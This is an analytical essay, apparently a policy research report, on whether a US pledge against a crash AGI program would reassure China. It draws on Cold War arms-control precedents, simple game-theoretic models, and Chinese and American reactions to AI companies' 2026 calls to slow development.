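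Arms control later weakened the designers' position. They had rushed to build a spacecraft that would carry early equipment for a laser weapon, but after Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, Moscow cancelled the experiments on board that looked like weapons tests. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit on May 15, 1987, because of a software error, and by September work on its successor had stopped. The leadership had meanwhile approved cheaper countermeasures, such as missiles that burn out faster and weapons that attack SDI's satellites. It was confident enough in these to negotiate cuts in missiles without first getting rid of SDI.

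Podvig found no evidence that SDI added measurably to the burden on the Soviet economy, since few of the Soviet projects were new and most never got beyond paper. But Kataev worked with the defense industry, so the evidence in his papers probably covers programs better than what frightened the Politburo, the Party's ruling body. Some of SDI's effects outlasted the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers began work in 1987 on a gliding warhead to get past the shield, and Russia tested it again in 2004 and presented it as part of its answer to a later American missile defense.

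### The hydrogen bomb

The US government seriously considered both announcing and renouncing a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Washington learned in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb. The next month the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an "all-out" effort to build a far more powerful weapon, which they called the Super. All eight members present at the General Advisory Committee (1949), led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against it. They also wanted the government to declassify enough about the weapon to explain the decision in public.

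The members of the General Advisory Committee, which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission on the hydrogen bomb in 1949, disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the bomb, partly in the hope of setting an example. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the president to call the weapon wrong and invite other countries to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop it. They thought such a pledge would be reasonably safe without inspectors. The whole committee agreed that no one could be sure a design worked without exploding one, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that instruments would detect another country's progress toward a test. They also argued that if a country cheated, the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

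Truman rejected the advice. On January 31, 1950, he announced that he had directed the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until the world agreed on a satisfactory plan for international control.

Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. According to sakharov.space, a website about the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the government had set up a special group in Moscow in June 1948 to design one, and Sakharov belonged to it. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow, had passed on such elaborate material about the American work that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive effort. They responded by adding Sakharov's group to their existing team of theorists. But the Americans had no intensive effort then, and more than a year later Oppenheimer's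 committee was still debating whether to start one.

Soviet leaders had wrongly concluded from genuine documents that the United States already had a crash program, so Truman's announcement could only confirm what they believed, though it may still have hurried them. On February 26, 1950, less than four weeks after he spoke, the Soviet government issued a decree that set a timetable for a hydrogen bomb, but the Soviet program had been running for twenty months and may have been due for one anyway. The Americans exploded a huge experimental device in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a smaller weapon that used some hydrogen fuel in August 1953. Wellerstein (2014) recounts in *Sakharov’s turning point* that the Soviets set off their first megaton-range bomb, with a force measured in millions of tons of TNT, in November 1955.

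Sakharov, later a famous Soviet dissident, thought a pledge would have done no better. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he judged that Soviet leaders would have seen any American decision to hold back as either "a clever feint" or stupidity. He thought they would have pressed on in both cases, to avoid the trap or to profit from the mistake.

Sakharov's opinion deserves weight because he worked inside the program and had no reason by then to flatter Washington or Moscow. But he was a physicist who did not make the decision, and he was guessing about something that never happened. His guess also fits Stalin's last years better than it fits the Soviet Union in general. What the archives have since shown about Fuchs makes the guess more plausible, because a leadership that had read secret American papers as proof of an all-out program would have had particular reason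 to see a public promise as a trick.

Herbert York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's opposition was basically correct in hindsight. His verdict seems opposed to Sakharov's, but they can both be right, because Sakharov was asking whether Moscow would have believed a promise, and Fermi and Rabi had designed theirs to be tolerable if it didn't. If the Soviets had ignored the pledge and tested in August 1953, as they really did, the United States would have lost time but not been defenseless, since it would have detected the test and had more than a thousand atomic bombs in its arsenal.

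### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, Nixon renounced all deadly biological weapons on behalf of the United States (Nixon 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). He confined future work to defenses such as immunization, ordered the Pentagon to recommend how to dispose of existing stocks, and supported a British draft treaty to ban such weapons worldwide.

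The secret orders matched the public ones fairly well. The classified text in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* contains the same renunciation, but it also permits research into the offensive side of biological agents where defense requires it. The exception is sensible, since designing a vaccine against a weapon requires some knowledge of the weapon, but it meant that a foreign observer would still see American scientists handling dangerous germs.

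After Nixon renounced biological weapons, the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, according to CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviet Union first opposed the treaty Britain had proposed, but it changed its position in 1971 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Judged by the treaty, Nixon's renunciation would have looked like one of the great successes of the Cold War.

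In the same years the Soviet government began a new and far larger biological weapons program. Raymond Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971. The program ran for about twenty years and used genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make germs deadlier or harder to treat. The government hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian agency called Biopreparat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had violated the treaty, but Vladimir Putin's government later withdrew the admission.

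Soviet officials seem to have doubted the Americans. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former weapons laboratories that the Army was handing over to cancer researchers, and complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed had all attended briefings at which the KGB told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Ken Alibek, who became first deputy chief of Biopreparat in 1988 and defected to the United States in 1992, recalled in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." Alibek was about nineteen when Nixon spoke and joined Biopreparat several years later, so his "we" is better evidence of the culture he entered than of what the people who made the decision believed.

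American intelligence had encouraged Soviet disbelief in Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a deception campaign about chemical and biological weapons, which Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* describes as an attempt to mislead Soviet intelligence and defense scientists. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, found in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the campaign spread the false claim that a secret American biological program had survived the renunciation. One of its channels was a Soviet general working for American intelligence. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports historians' judgment that the campaign was "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what Soviet officials already suspected. A Soviet analyst who trusted stolen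 secrets over public statements, normally a sound habit, would have concluded that Nixon was lying.

It is much less clear that disbelief in Nixon's renunciation caused the Soviet program. Garthoff traced a top-secret Soviet decree from August 1967, more than two years before Nixon's announcement, that ordered new chemical and biological preparations in response to what Moscow believed was a successful American effort. Soviet biologists also wanted money to catch up, because their science had fallen far behind during decades in which the state banned ordinary genetics. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov saw weapons as the surest way to get that money. Colleagues remembered him saying that the Party would fund one weapon sooner than ten medicines, though the remark may be apocryphal. Zilinskas does not list distrust of Nixon among his six causes of the decision, and it appears only indirectly,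 in the scientists' claim that the United States was doing similar work.

The renunciation might even have had the opposite effect on some officers in the Soviet defense ministry. They thought biological weapons pointless next to nuclear ones, and Zilinskas thinks the American decision may have strengthened this view. He infers that General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the program and wanted to expand it, answered them by claiming that the Americans had merely moved the work out of the Defense Department and into companies and universities. If so, the doubters lost to a false report that American agents had helped to write in part, even though the renunciation was genuine.

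Alibek came to think that the most senior Soviet officials had known all along that there was no American program, since their excellent spies had never found real evidence of one. If so, the warnings about it were meant for the staff. The planners wanted the weapons for a different reason, which was that the Americans would have no defenses against weapons they didn't suspect. Sakharov's two readings of American restraint, as a trick or as stupidity, may therefore both have been present in the same government, with the laboratories told of a trick while their leaders saw an opportunity.

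Inspections helped, but only slowly. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet team that visited American sites of its own choosing. One officer tasted a suspicious pile of powder and found that it was road salt, and another stopped the bus to climb a water tower. Alibek became convinced that the American program had ended when he saw dust on the floor, insulation cracking with age, and an abandoned notebook from 1973, and learned that the army's research center had two anthrax specialists while his own side had two thousand. The military members of the team were not persuaded. Their own system had rehearsed its staff to deceive visitors, so they took the Americans' openness for good preparation. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published documents showing that top leaders in Moscow had been debating how to keep covering up their own program.

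None of this makes Nixon's decision a mistake for the United States, which had nuclear weapons and gave up little. In PBS's *Plague War*, the biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged the decision, argued that many more countries would have built vigorous biological weapons programs if Washington had kept its own. That claim is hard to test, but the benefit he described would not have depended on whether Moscow believed the United States.

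### Kennedy, Gorbachev and nuclear tests

In a speech on June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also said that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that it was the best by any American president since Roosevelt. On August 5, the three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

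Khrushchev already had strong reasons to agree when Kennedy gave his speech. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both men eight months earlier, Soviet relations with China were breaking down, and days before the speech Khrushchev had accepted the idea of talks in Moscow. Kennedy was also giving up little that he needed. His military had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could continue testing underground, which it did. Soviet instruments would have detected any American atmospheric test.

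Both superpowers had stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but Khrushchev resumed in September 1961 with a long series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion ever. The US government therefore had reason to feel cheated when Kennedy made his promise, but the promise was easier to accept because each side would know at once if the other broke it.

On July 31, 1963, China's government called the Limited Test Ban Treaty a fraud, arguing that it let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals while stopping other states from getting any. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. The debate about AGI usually considers only two states, but a promise that reassures one state can look to another like an attempt by the leaders to stop others from catching up.

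On July 29, 1985, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions from August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined in. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda. Officials pointed out that the Soviets had just rushed through a series of tests and so could easily pause, and they invited Soviet experts to watch an American test in Nevada instead.

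Gorbachev extended the pause several times, and the Soviet Union set off no nuclear explosion until February 26, 1987. The United States carried out more than twenty tests in the meantime. In the summer of 1986 Velikhov, the physicist who had judged SDI so far off, helped a private American environmental group set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union normally kept foreigners far from such places, but letting them in did not change the administration's answer.

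American seismologists could tell that the Soviets had stopped testing, so this was not a case of a rival disbelieving a promise. The administration rejected the invitation to stop as well because it wanted to continue underground testing, which it saw as necessary to keep its warheads reliable. A government that wants to continue a program can call the other side's restraint propaganda without denying that the restraint is real.

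A smaller Soviet pause got a better response. In August 1983 Moscow announced that it would stop testing anti-satellite weapons. Podvig sees this as an extension of earlier Soviet diplomacy on space weapons rather than an answer to SDI. The US Air Force continued testing and destroyed a satellite in September 1985, but later that year Congress barred further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union continued its pause. The Reagan administration and Congress had the same information about Soviet behavior but drew opposite conclusions about what to do.

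The promise also had unplanned effects in Moscow. In 1989 and 1990, the pause complicated engineers' work on modernizing an old anti-satellite weapon, and the foreign ministry tried several times to have the project cancelled. The ministry failed, and the Soviet Union put the weapon into service in April 1991.

### The cuts of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its land-based short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and take such weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took American bombers off alert and asked Moscow to do something similar. Gorbachev replied on October 5 with pledges that matched much of Bush's list, and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Yeltsin went further the following January. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without negotiating a treaty.

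Gorbachev had good reasons to agree quickly. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow him in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and its short-range warheads were spread across republics that were about to become independent. Bush was worried about those warheads too. Each side wanted to do roughly what the other was asking, and the announcements gave both leaders a way to justify doing it without months of bargaining.

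Neither the United States nor Russia had the right to inspect the other's arms cuts, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all of its promises. Those doubts had modest consequences because each country kept a large force of long-range missiles that the cuts did not affect.

### What the believed promises had in common

States actually made five of these promises. One can compare them by whether the state did something its rival could see, whether it gave the rival a quick chance to respond in kind, and whether the rival already wanted to do so.

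| Promise | Visible act | Quick chance to reciprocate | Was the rival already inclined to agree? | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon, biological weapons, 1969 | Destroyed stocks, opened laboratories | Yes, a draft treaty | No | Signed the treaty and secretly broke it |
| Soviet anti-satellite pause, 1983 | Stopped tests | Yes | Congress was, the White House was not | Tested until 1985, then Congress stopped it |
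| Kennedy, atmospheric tests, 1963 | Stopped tests | Yes, talks in Moscow | Yes | Signed a treaty within eight weeks |
| Gorbachev, all nuclear tests, 1985 | Stopped tests, let in seismologists | Yes | No | Kept testing |
| Bush, short-range weapons, 1991 | Withdrew weapons | Yes | Yes | Matched much of it in eight days |

All five came with a visible act and an early chance to respond, including those that failed, so neither can have been enough. The rival's own wishes separate the successes from the failures much better. This explanation needs care, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a government that agreed must have wanted to. For 1963 and 1991, there is some independent evidence that the rival was willing, such as Khrushchev's agreement to talks before the speech and Gorbachev's fear of losing control of his warheads. For the failures, the Soviet decree of 1967 and the Reagan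 administration's plans for further testing are similar evidence that the rival was unwilling.

The five cases are also a poor sample, because they are the ones historians remember. Governments have probably dropped many weapons projects without saying so, and a rival that quietly relaxed would have left little trace. The table does show that sincerity and openness are not enough to make a rival follow, since Nixon and Gorbachev were both sincere and fairly open and their rivals did not follow.

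The promises that worked were also limited and easy to reverse. Kennedy's applied only as long as other states held back, and Bush kept his long-range missiles. Fermi and Rabi took a similar approach when they invited other countries to join their pledge. The other six members of Oppenheimer's committee asked for an unqualified commitment that would have applied regardless of what Moscow did.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

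Outsiders can detect a nuclear test because the explosion shakes the ground or leaves radioactive dust in the air. Fermi and Rabi could trust a pledge without inspectors because they expected to detect a test. The arrival of AGI would give outsiders no such signal.

A state that forswears an AGI program may also lack a fallback. The United States could have risked a broken pledge on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 because it had atomic bombs, and Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear missiles. If superintelligence brought a decisive military advantage, a state that held back and was deceived might have nothing left to retaliate with. If it did not, existing weapons would still be a fallback, and the Cold War cases would be a better guide.

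Most of the renunciations concerned weapons that their owners could do without. Oppenheimer's committee could find no peaceful use for the hydrogen bomb, whereas a state that gave up AGI would also give up the medicines and economic growth it expected. That makes the promise harder to keep and gives a suspicious rival more reason to doubt it. By 1963 and 1991, both sides had had the weapons in question for years and knew roughly what they were worth. Only the 1949 debate was, like the one over AGI, about something nobody had yet built.

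Biological weapons are the closest match to AI. Scientists can make them in ordinary-looking laboratories, with equipment also used in medicine and without tests that could be detected from a distance, and research for defense looks much like research for attack. The precedent is discouraging, because the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons and cheated for twenty years. AI is an even harder case, because American companies really do most of the advanced work. Smirnov supposedly argued that Washington had only moved its forbidden germ weapons work into private companies, which was false. A Chinese official who responded to an American renunciation of AGI with the same argument would be right about where the work is done.

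## Would a promise not to run a crash program reassure, or look like cover?

A bare promise not to run a crash program would probably reassure a rival a little, and its hawks hardly at all. No government has renounced an AGI program, so the evidence is indirect and comes partly from game theory and partly from research on how leaders judge each other's gestures. The closest real test came in September 2026, when the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development. Commentators in Beijing and Washington mostly looked for a hidden motive.

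### Why a promise might help

Officials in a rival government disagree, so a promise does not have to convince all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five Chinese officials vote on whether to start a crash program. All five think there is a 0.375 chance that the United States will hold back, the same estimate planners reached in the earlier example after hearing one American call for a program. To favor holding back themselves, the five officials need that chance to be at least 0.2, 0.3, 0.39, 0.5 and 0.6, respectively, so they vote three to two to race. If an American promise raised everyone's estimate to 0.40, the official who needed 0.39 would switch and China would hold back. If that official had needed 0.45, the promise would not have changed the vote.

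Moderates in a suspicious government also take a personal risk when they argue for restraint. Without a promise from the American president to quote, a Chinese official would have to defend a private guess about American intentions, and would take the blame if it was wrong.

If the United States promised not to run a crash program, Chinese hawks would lose some of the evidence they cite, as Soviet weapons designers would have if Reagan had never announced his missile shield. The promise would also give the president a reason to contradict any commission that called for a crash program. If the president did so, Chinese hawks would have to quote people whom the American government had disowned.

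Katzke and Futerman note that a state that breaks a public promise risks a loss of credibility and perhaps other social penalties. Allies who had limited their own programs because of the promise would be especially angry. Katzke and Futerman also expect trust to reinforce itself once states have watched each other keep an agreement for a while, though that works only if each can tell whether the other is keeping it.

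Mazarr thinks that his proposed promise not to attack AI projects would at least create a baseline for further steps. He suggests that the United States write it into formal doctrine and use new AI abilities with restraint, so that it does not seem intent on subjugating others. A promise not to run a crash program could be a similar starting point, but it would be a larger concession, because the state making it gives up a possible advantage of its own.

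### How much confidence a bare promise buys

Suppose Chinese planners initially see a 0.375 probability that the United States will hold back from a crash program. Suppose also that it would promise not to run one with probability 0.9 if it meant to hold back and 0.8 if it meant to cheat. An honest government might refuse because its lawyers or generals dislike limiting their own options, and a cheat might refuse for fear of getting caught. Out of 1,000 cases, the United States would hold back in 375 and promise in about 338 of those. It would race in the other 625 and promise in 500 of those. Planners who hear the promise should therefore raise their probability that the United States will hold back from 0.375 to 338/838, or about 0.40.

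The call for a crash program had cut that confidence from 0.6 to 0.375, and the promise restores only a small part of the loss. The promise also changes none of the decisions in the earlier examples. Planners who needed a confidence of 1/9 or 1/3 were already holding back, and planners who needed 1/2 or 11/19 (about 0.58) would still race.

A promise does better when cheats are less willing to make it. In the table, an honest state always makes it with probability 0.9.

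| Chance that a cheat would make the promise | Confidence after the promise | Whom it wins over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.375 | Nobody |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | Nobody |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | Planners who need 1/2 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | Planners who need 1/2 or 11/19 |

Refusing to make the promise would hurt more than making it would help. If China asked for a renunciation and the United States declined, Chinese confidence would fall from 0.375 to about 0.23 under the same probabilities, because cheats decline twice as often as honest states. Planners who needed confidence of 1/3 to hold back would start to race. This applies only if Beijing thinks an honest United States would rarely refuse. But Washington often turns down arms control commitments for reasons unrelated to cheating, and Chinese analysts know this.

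Promises may not be any more reassuring in a trust dilemma, even though both sides want the same outcome, for a reason the economist Robert Aumann explained in 1990. In the corrected payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap*, a state that races gets 2 points if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races too. Even a state that has decided to race therefore wants its rival to hold back, and will say whatever encourages that. People who play such games for small sums in laboratories tend to cooperate more after they exchange messages, but they have much less to fear from a liar than a government does.

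### Can embarrassment keep a state honest?

Katzke and Futerman call a public statement a "relatively weak commitment device". A strong one would change the payoffs enough that a state preferred to hold back even if its rival raced. They conclude that no realistic commitment can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. But on their corrected payoffs, when the rival races, racing is worth 1 point and holding back is worth 0, so any penalty above 1 point for breaking the promise would be enough. Their conclusion fits better with the version in which holding back alone is worth −10. The penalty then has to exceed 11 points, which is more than the 10 that mutual restraint is worth.

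Secrecy makes the penalty weaker still. In the earlier example about sabotage, a false promise made a well-hidden program worth 37 points more and left the rival only a 0.2 chance of noticing it in time. If the cheating state is embarrassed only when the rival notices, the embarrassment would have to be a loss of about 180 points to cancel the gain from lying, which is more than the 100 points the finished project was worth. If superintelligence brought a decisive military advantage, a state that succeeded would have little reason to worry about its reputation afterwards.

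A conditional commitment is more realistic, and Katzke and Futerman think it could work if it were credible. One state promises to hold back as long as the other does, which gives the other a reason to make the same promise. An honest state in a trust dilemma loses nothing by making this offer, because it already wants to hold back if the other does. Kennedy's promise on atmospheric tests took this form, but a secret AGI program is much harder to detect than a nuclear test.

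### What the promise leaves out

Even if Beijing fully believed a US promise not to run a crash program, American companies would still be free to do the work. Suppose Chinese planners see a 10 percent chance that a US government program will produce a decisive lead and a 30 percent chance that private companies will. The promise could remove at most 10 of those 40 percentage points, and fewer if officials quietly gave the companies the money and computers they would have given the program. A careful Chinese reader would therefore look at federal contracts before judging the president's sincerity.

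A Chinese promise would have a similar problem. Remler thinks Chinese companies cannot refuse the Party. An American who shares that view could treat any ambitious AI project at Alibaba as a breach, even if Beijing had not ordered it. Each government would have to decide what its promise covers, and a narrower promise would be easier to keep but less reassuring.

A promise could even raise a rival's interest in AGI. Benjamin Todd heard in China that a high-profile American project would make Beijing take AGI seriously. An American promise not to build it might have some of the same effect, because governments rarely renounce things they consider worthless. But if the reasons given for the promise persuaded Chinese planners that AGI was much more dangerous than they had thought, they could hold back at 0.375 whether or not they believed the promise, as in the earlier example about the warning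 in *Qiushi*.

### Who believes a gesture

The calculations so far assume that everyone in Beijing reads a promise the same way and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who has modeled reassurance, also assumes that states are rational. In his model, each of two states knows whether it is trustworthy but not whether the other is. They deal first over something small, then over something large. A trustworthy state can make an early gesture that an untrustworthy one would avoid, because the latter would be giving up an advantage it means to use. The gesture has to be small enough for a trustworthy state to survive a bad response, but large enough to keep an untrustworthy one from making it.

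Kydd argued that Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s met both conditions. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many intermediate-range missiles as the United States did, and in 1988 Gorbachev announced that it would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men without asking for an equal cut in return. A bare renunciation of AGI meets only one of the conditions, because an honest state can safely make it but so can a state that plans to cheat.

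Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article on the security dilemma Katzke and Futerman cite for their idea of a trust dilemma, was less confident that governments read gestures coolly. In a 1970 book he distinguished signals, which mean whatever the two sides understand them to mean, from indices, which provide some evidence in themselves because they are hard to fake. A promise not to run a crash program is a signal, while an empty building site where planners had expected a data center is closer to an index.

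Jervis's 1976 book on misperception drew on psychology and diplomatic history to argue that leaders fit new evidence to what they already believe. They also tend to see other governments as more centralized and deliberate than those governments are. Leaders tend to credit their own influence when a rival does something welcome, and to blame the rival's intentions when it does something unwelcome. American officials who heard a Chinese renunciation might therefore conclude that export controls had forced it and tighten them, which would teach Chinese leaders that restraint brings more pressure.

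Keren Yarhi-Milo used about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study what governments pay attention to when they judge an adversary's intentions. Her three cases were British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's views of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, and the Reagan administration's views of it at the end of the Cold War. Leaders relied heavily on their own expectations and on vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's weapons, which they were organized to count.

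If the same pattern holds for AI, a promise that Trump made to Xi in person might impress Xi more than a formal declaration would. Chinese intelligence analysts would keep counting American data centers. Since companies are building those for commercial reasons, the count would keep rising even after an honest renunciation, and the analysts would report that nothing had changed. Xi would be more likely to believe a lie told persuasively in person, and his analysts would be more likely to miss real restraint. These predictions about the Chinese government rest on only three cases from Western archives, and its own files are closed.

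In survey experiments published in 2020, Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun studied how the American public interprets costly signals. They found that people readily accept evidence that suits their general outlook on foreign policy and look for reasons to dismiss evidence that doesn't. A hawk and a dove can therefore disagree about how much weight to give the same costly gesture. This makes reassurance harder, since hawks are the people who most need to be persuaded. Officials have more information than survey respondents, but they may also have firmer views to defend.

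A promise not to run a crash program can widen disagreement about whether a rival is holding back, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hawk puts the chance of the rival's restraint at 0.2 and a dove puts it at 0.6. If both assume that an honest state would make the promise with probability 0.9 and a cheat with probability 0.8, the hawk moves to 0.22 and the dove to 0.63, so the gap barely changes. Now suppose the hawk thinks a cheat would certainly make the promise and an honest state would do so with probability 0.8, while the dove still gives an honest state 0.9 but a cheat only 0.4. The hawk's estimate then falls to 0.17 and the dove's rises to 0.77, which widens the gap from 0.4 to 0.6.

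### How Beijing read the calls to slow down

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An official Chinese reply to the letter is hard to find. Beijing did respond in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the 12th calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours that day.

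None of this was a renunciation by a state, because company heads cannot commit the US government. Trump brushed the idea aside the same weekend. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that he said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese analyst heard American companies asking to slow down while the president, who runs the government, talked about winning.

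Amodei also asked for things that China was bound to dislike. In the essay, he urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models. He said that worldwide pacing would need China's cooperation, but warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

On September 14 Guo Jiakun, the spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presented this as a reply to Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had all called for a slowdown. Guo also called for the "open and inclusive development of AI", but he neither accepted a slower pace nor made a counteroffer. Less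 than two weeks later the same ministry said that it respected Washington's switch to the term "super intelligence". Beijing responded more sharply in public to an appeal for restraint than to a name that sounds like a boast. However, Trump and Xi held their summit between the two replies, so the tone may have changed more because of timing than because of what the Americans said.

State media went further. In an editorial, *Global Times*, the Party tabloid Hu Xijin used to edit, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the editors saw the essay's true aim as curbing China's AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", and keeping China out of global AI governance. The editors added that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely. They did not argue that AI is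 safe, so they were objecting to the American terms rather than to limits on AI.

Three Chinese researchers made a similar argument in a separate report in the same newspaper, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

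Stan also reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof of an American bid for "technological hegemony". It is doubtful that the ministry was referring to the essay, because Castillo and Chan link its similar remarks to an American security advisory, issued a few days earlier, that accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

If Liu's argument holds, it should also apply to restraint. If Anthropic is in effect part of the American state when it asks for chip controls, it is also part of the state when it slows its own work, and Chinese readers should count the slowdown as American restraint. They could object that a government can stop a company from slowing down, or rely on another company.

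Amodei's two requests fit together from an American point of view. A country with a wide lead loses less if it holds back and its rival doesn't. In the earlier payoffs, raising the value of holding back alone from −10 points to 0 cuts the confidence the United States needs from 58 percent to 11 percent. But the same chip controls make holding back alone more dangerous for China, which raises the confidence Beijing needs. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by Castillo and Chan, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to advanced computing.

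A call for restraint that comes with such demands can make a rival less confident that the restraint is sincere. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the US government had published Amodei's essay as its own policy. Chinese planners think the United States would attach these demands with probability 0.3 if it really meant to hold back, and 0.5 if it were trying to lock in its lead. Their confidence in American restraint would fall from 0.375 to about 0.26, and the offer would make them less willing to slow down themselves.

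Some Chinese engineers also distrust the American laboratories. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that spread widely in China. Liu wrote that delaying model training at one company would be pointless because other companies' models would develop anyway, and concluded, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Liu also did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. The post appeared the day after Amodei's essay, but Liu was reflecting on a new DeepSeek model and on Liu's own work, so the post is better evidence of the mood among Chinese engineers when they heard the American calls than of their reaction to those calls.

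### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, no incident prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff off capabilities teams. A company that was secretly rushing would be reluctant to delay, so the delay is better evidence of restraint than the September essay was.

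Anthropic's delay and its transfer of staff are still modest evidence for a rival. A six-week delay is short, and the company's existing models stayed on sale. Outsiders could not see when Anthropic had planned to start, so they cannot check that there was a delay. Transferring staff was a bigger sacrifice, but that also happened inside the company.

The business newspaper Yicai covered the delay the next morning in a short, neutral report by Fan Zhijing (2026), *Anthropic Postpones Pretraining of Its Next-Generation AI Model to January*. It also reported that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop a stronger one. Fan interpreted the decision only by noting that it came as the Democrats were regaining control of Congress, which encourages readers to attribute it to American politics. By December 5 the Chinese government had not visibly reacted, though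 it had had less than a week to do so. Fan's report shows that Chinese readers could learn of the delay without the hostile commentary that surrounded the September essay, perhaps because a company can delay its own training without demanding anything of China.

### How American critics read the same calls

American critics also suspected the companies' motives. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House "AI czar", had warned in June that overregulation could cost the United States its lead over China of only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). When the September warnings came, Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he advised the two companies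 to slow down if they wanted to and ask for nothing in return. Sacks thought that liability for harmful products should discipline AI companies, and he opposed government approval of models.

That advice is close to Kydd's reasoning. A company that slows down without asking for anything bears the loss itself, so observers learn more from it than from a company that wants new rules for everyone. Anthropic's delay came fairly close to this, but Amodei announced it in an essay that also asked for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one, and government power to block training or releases. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

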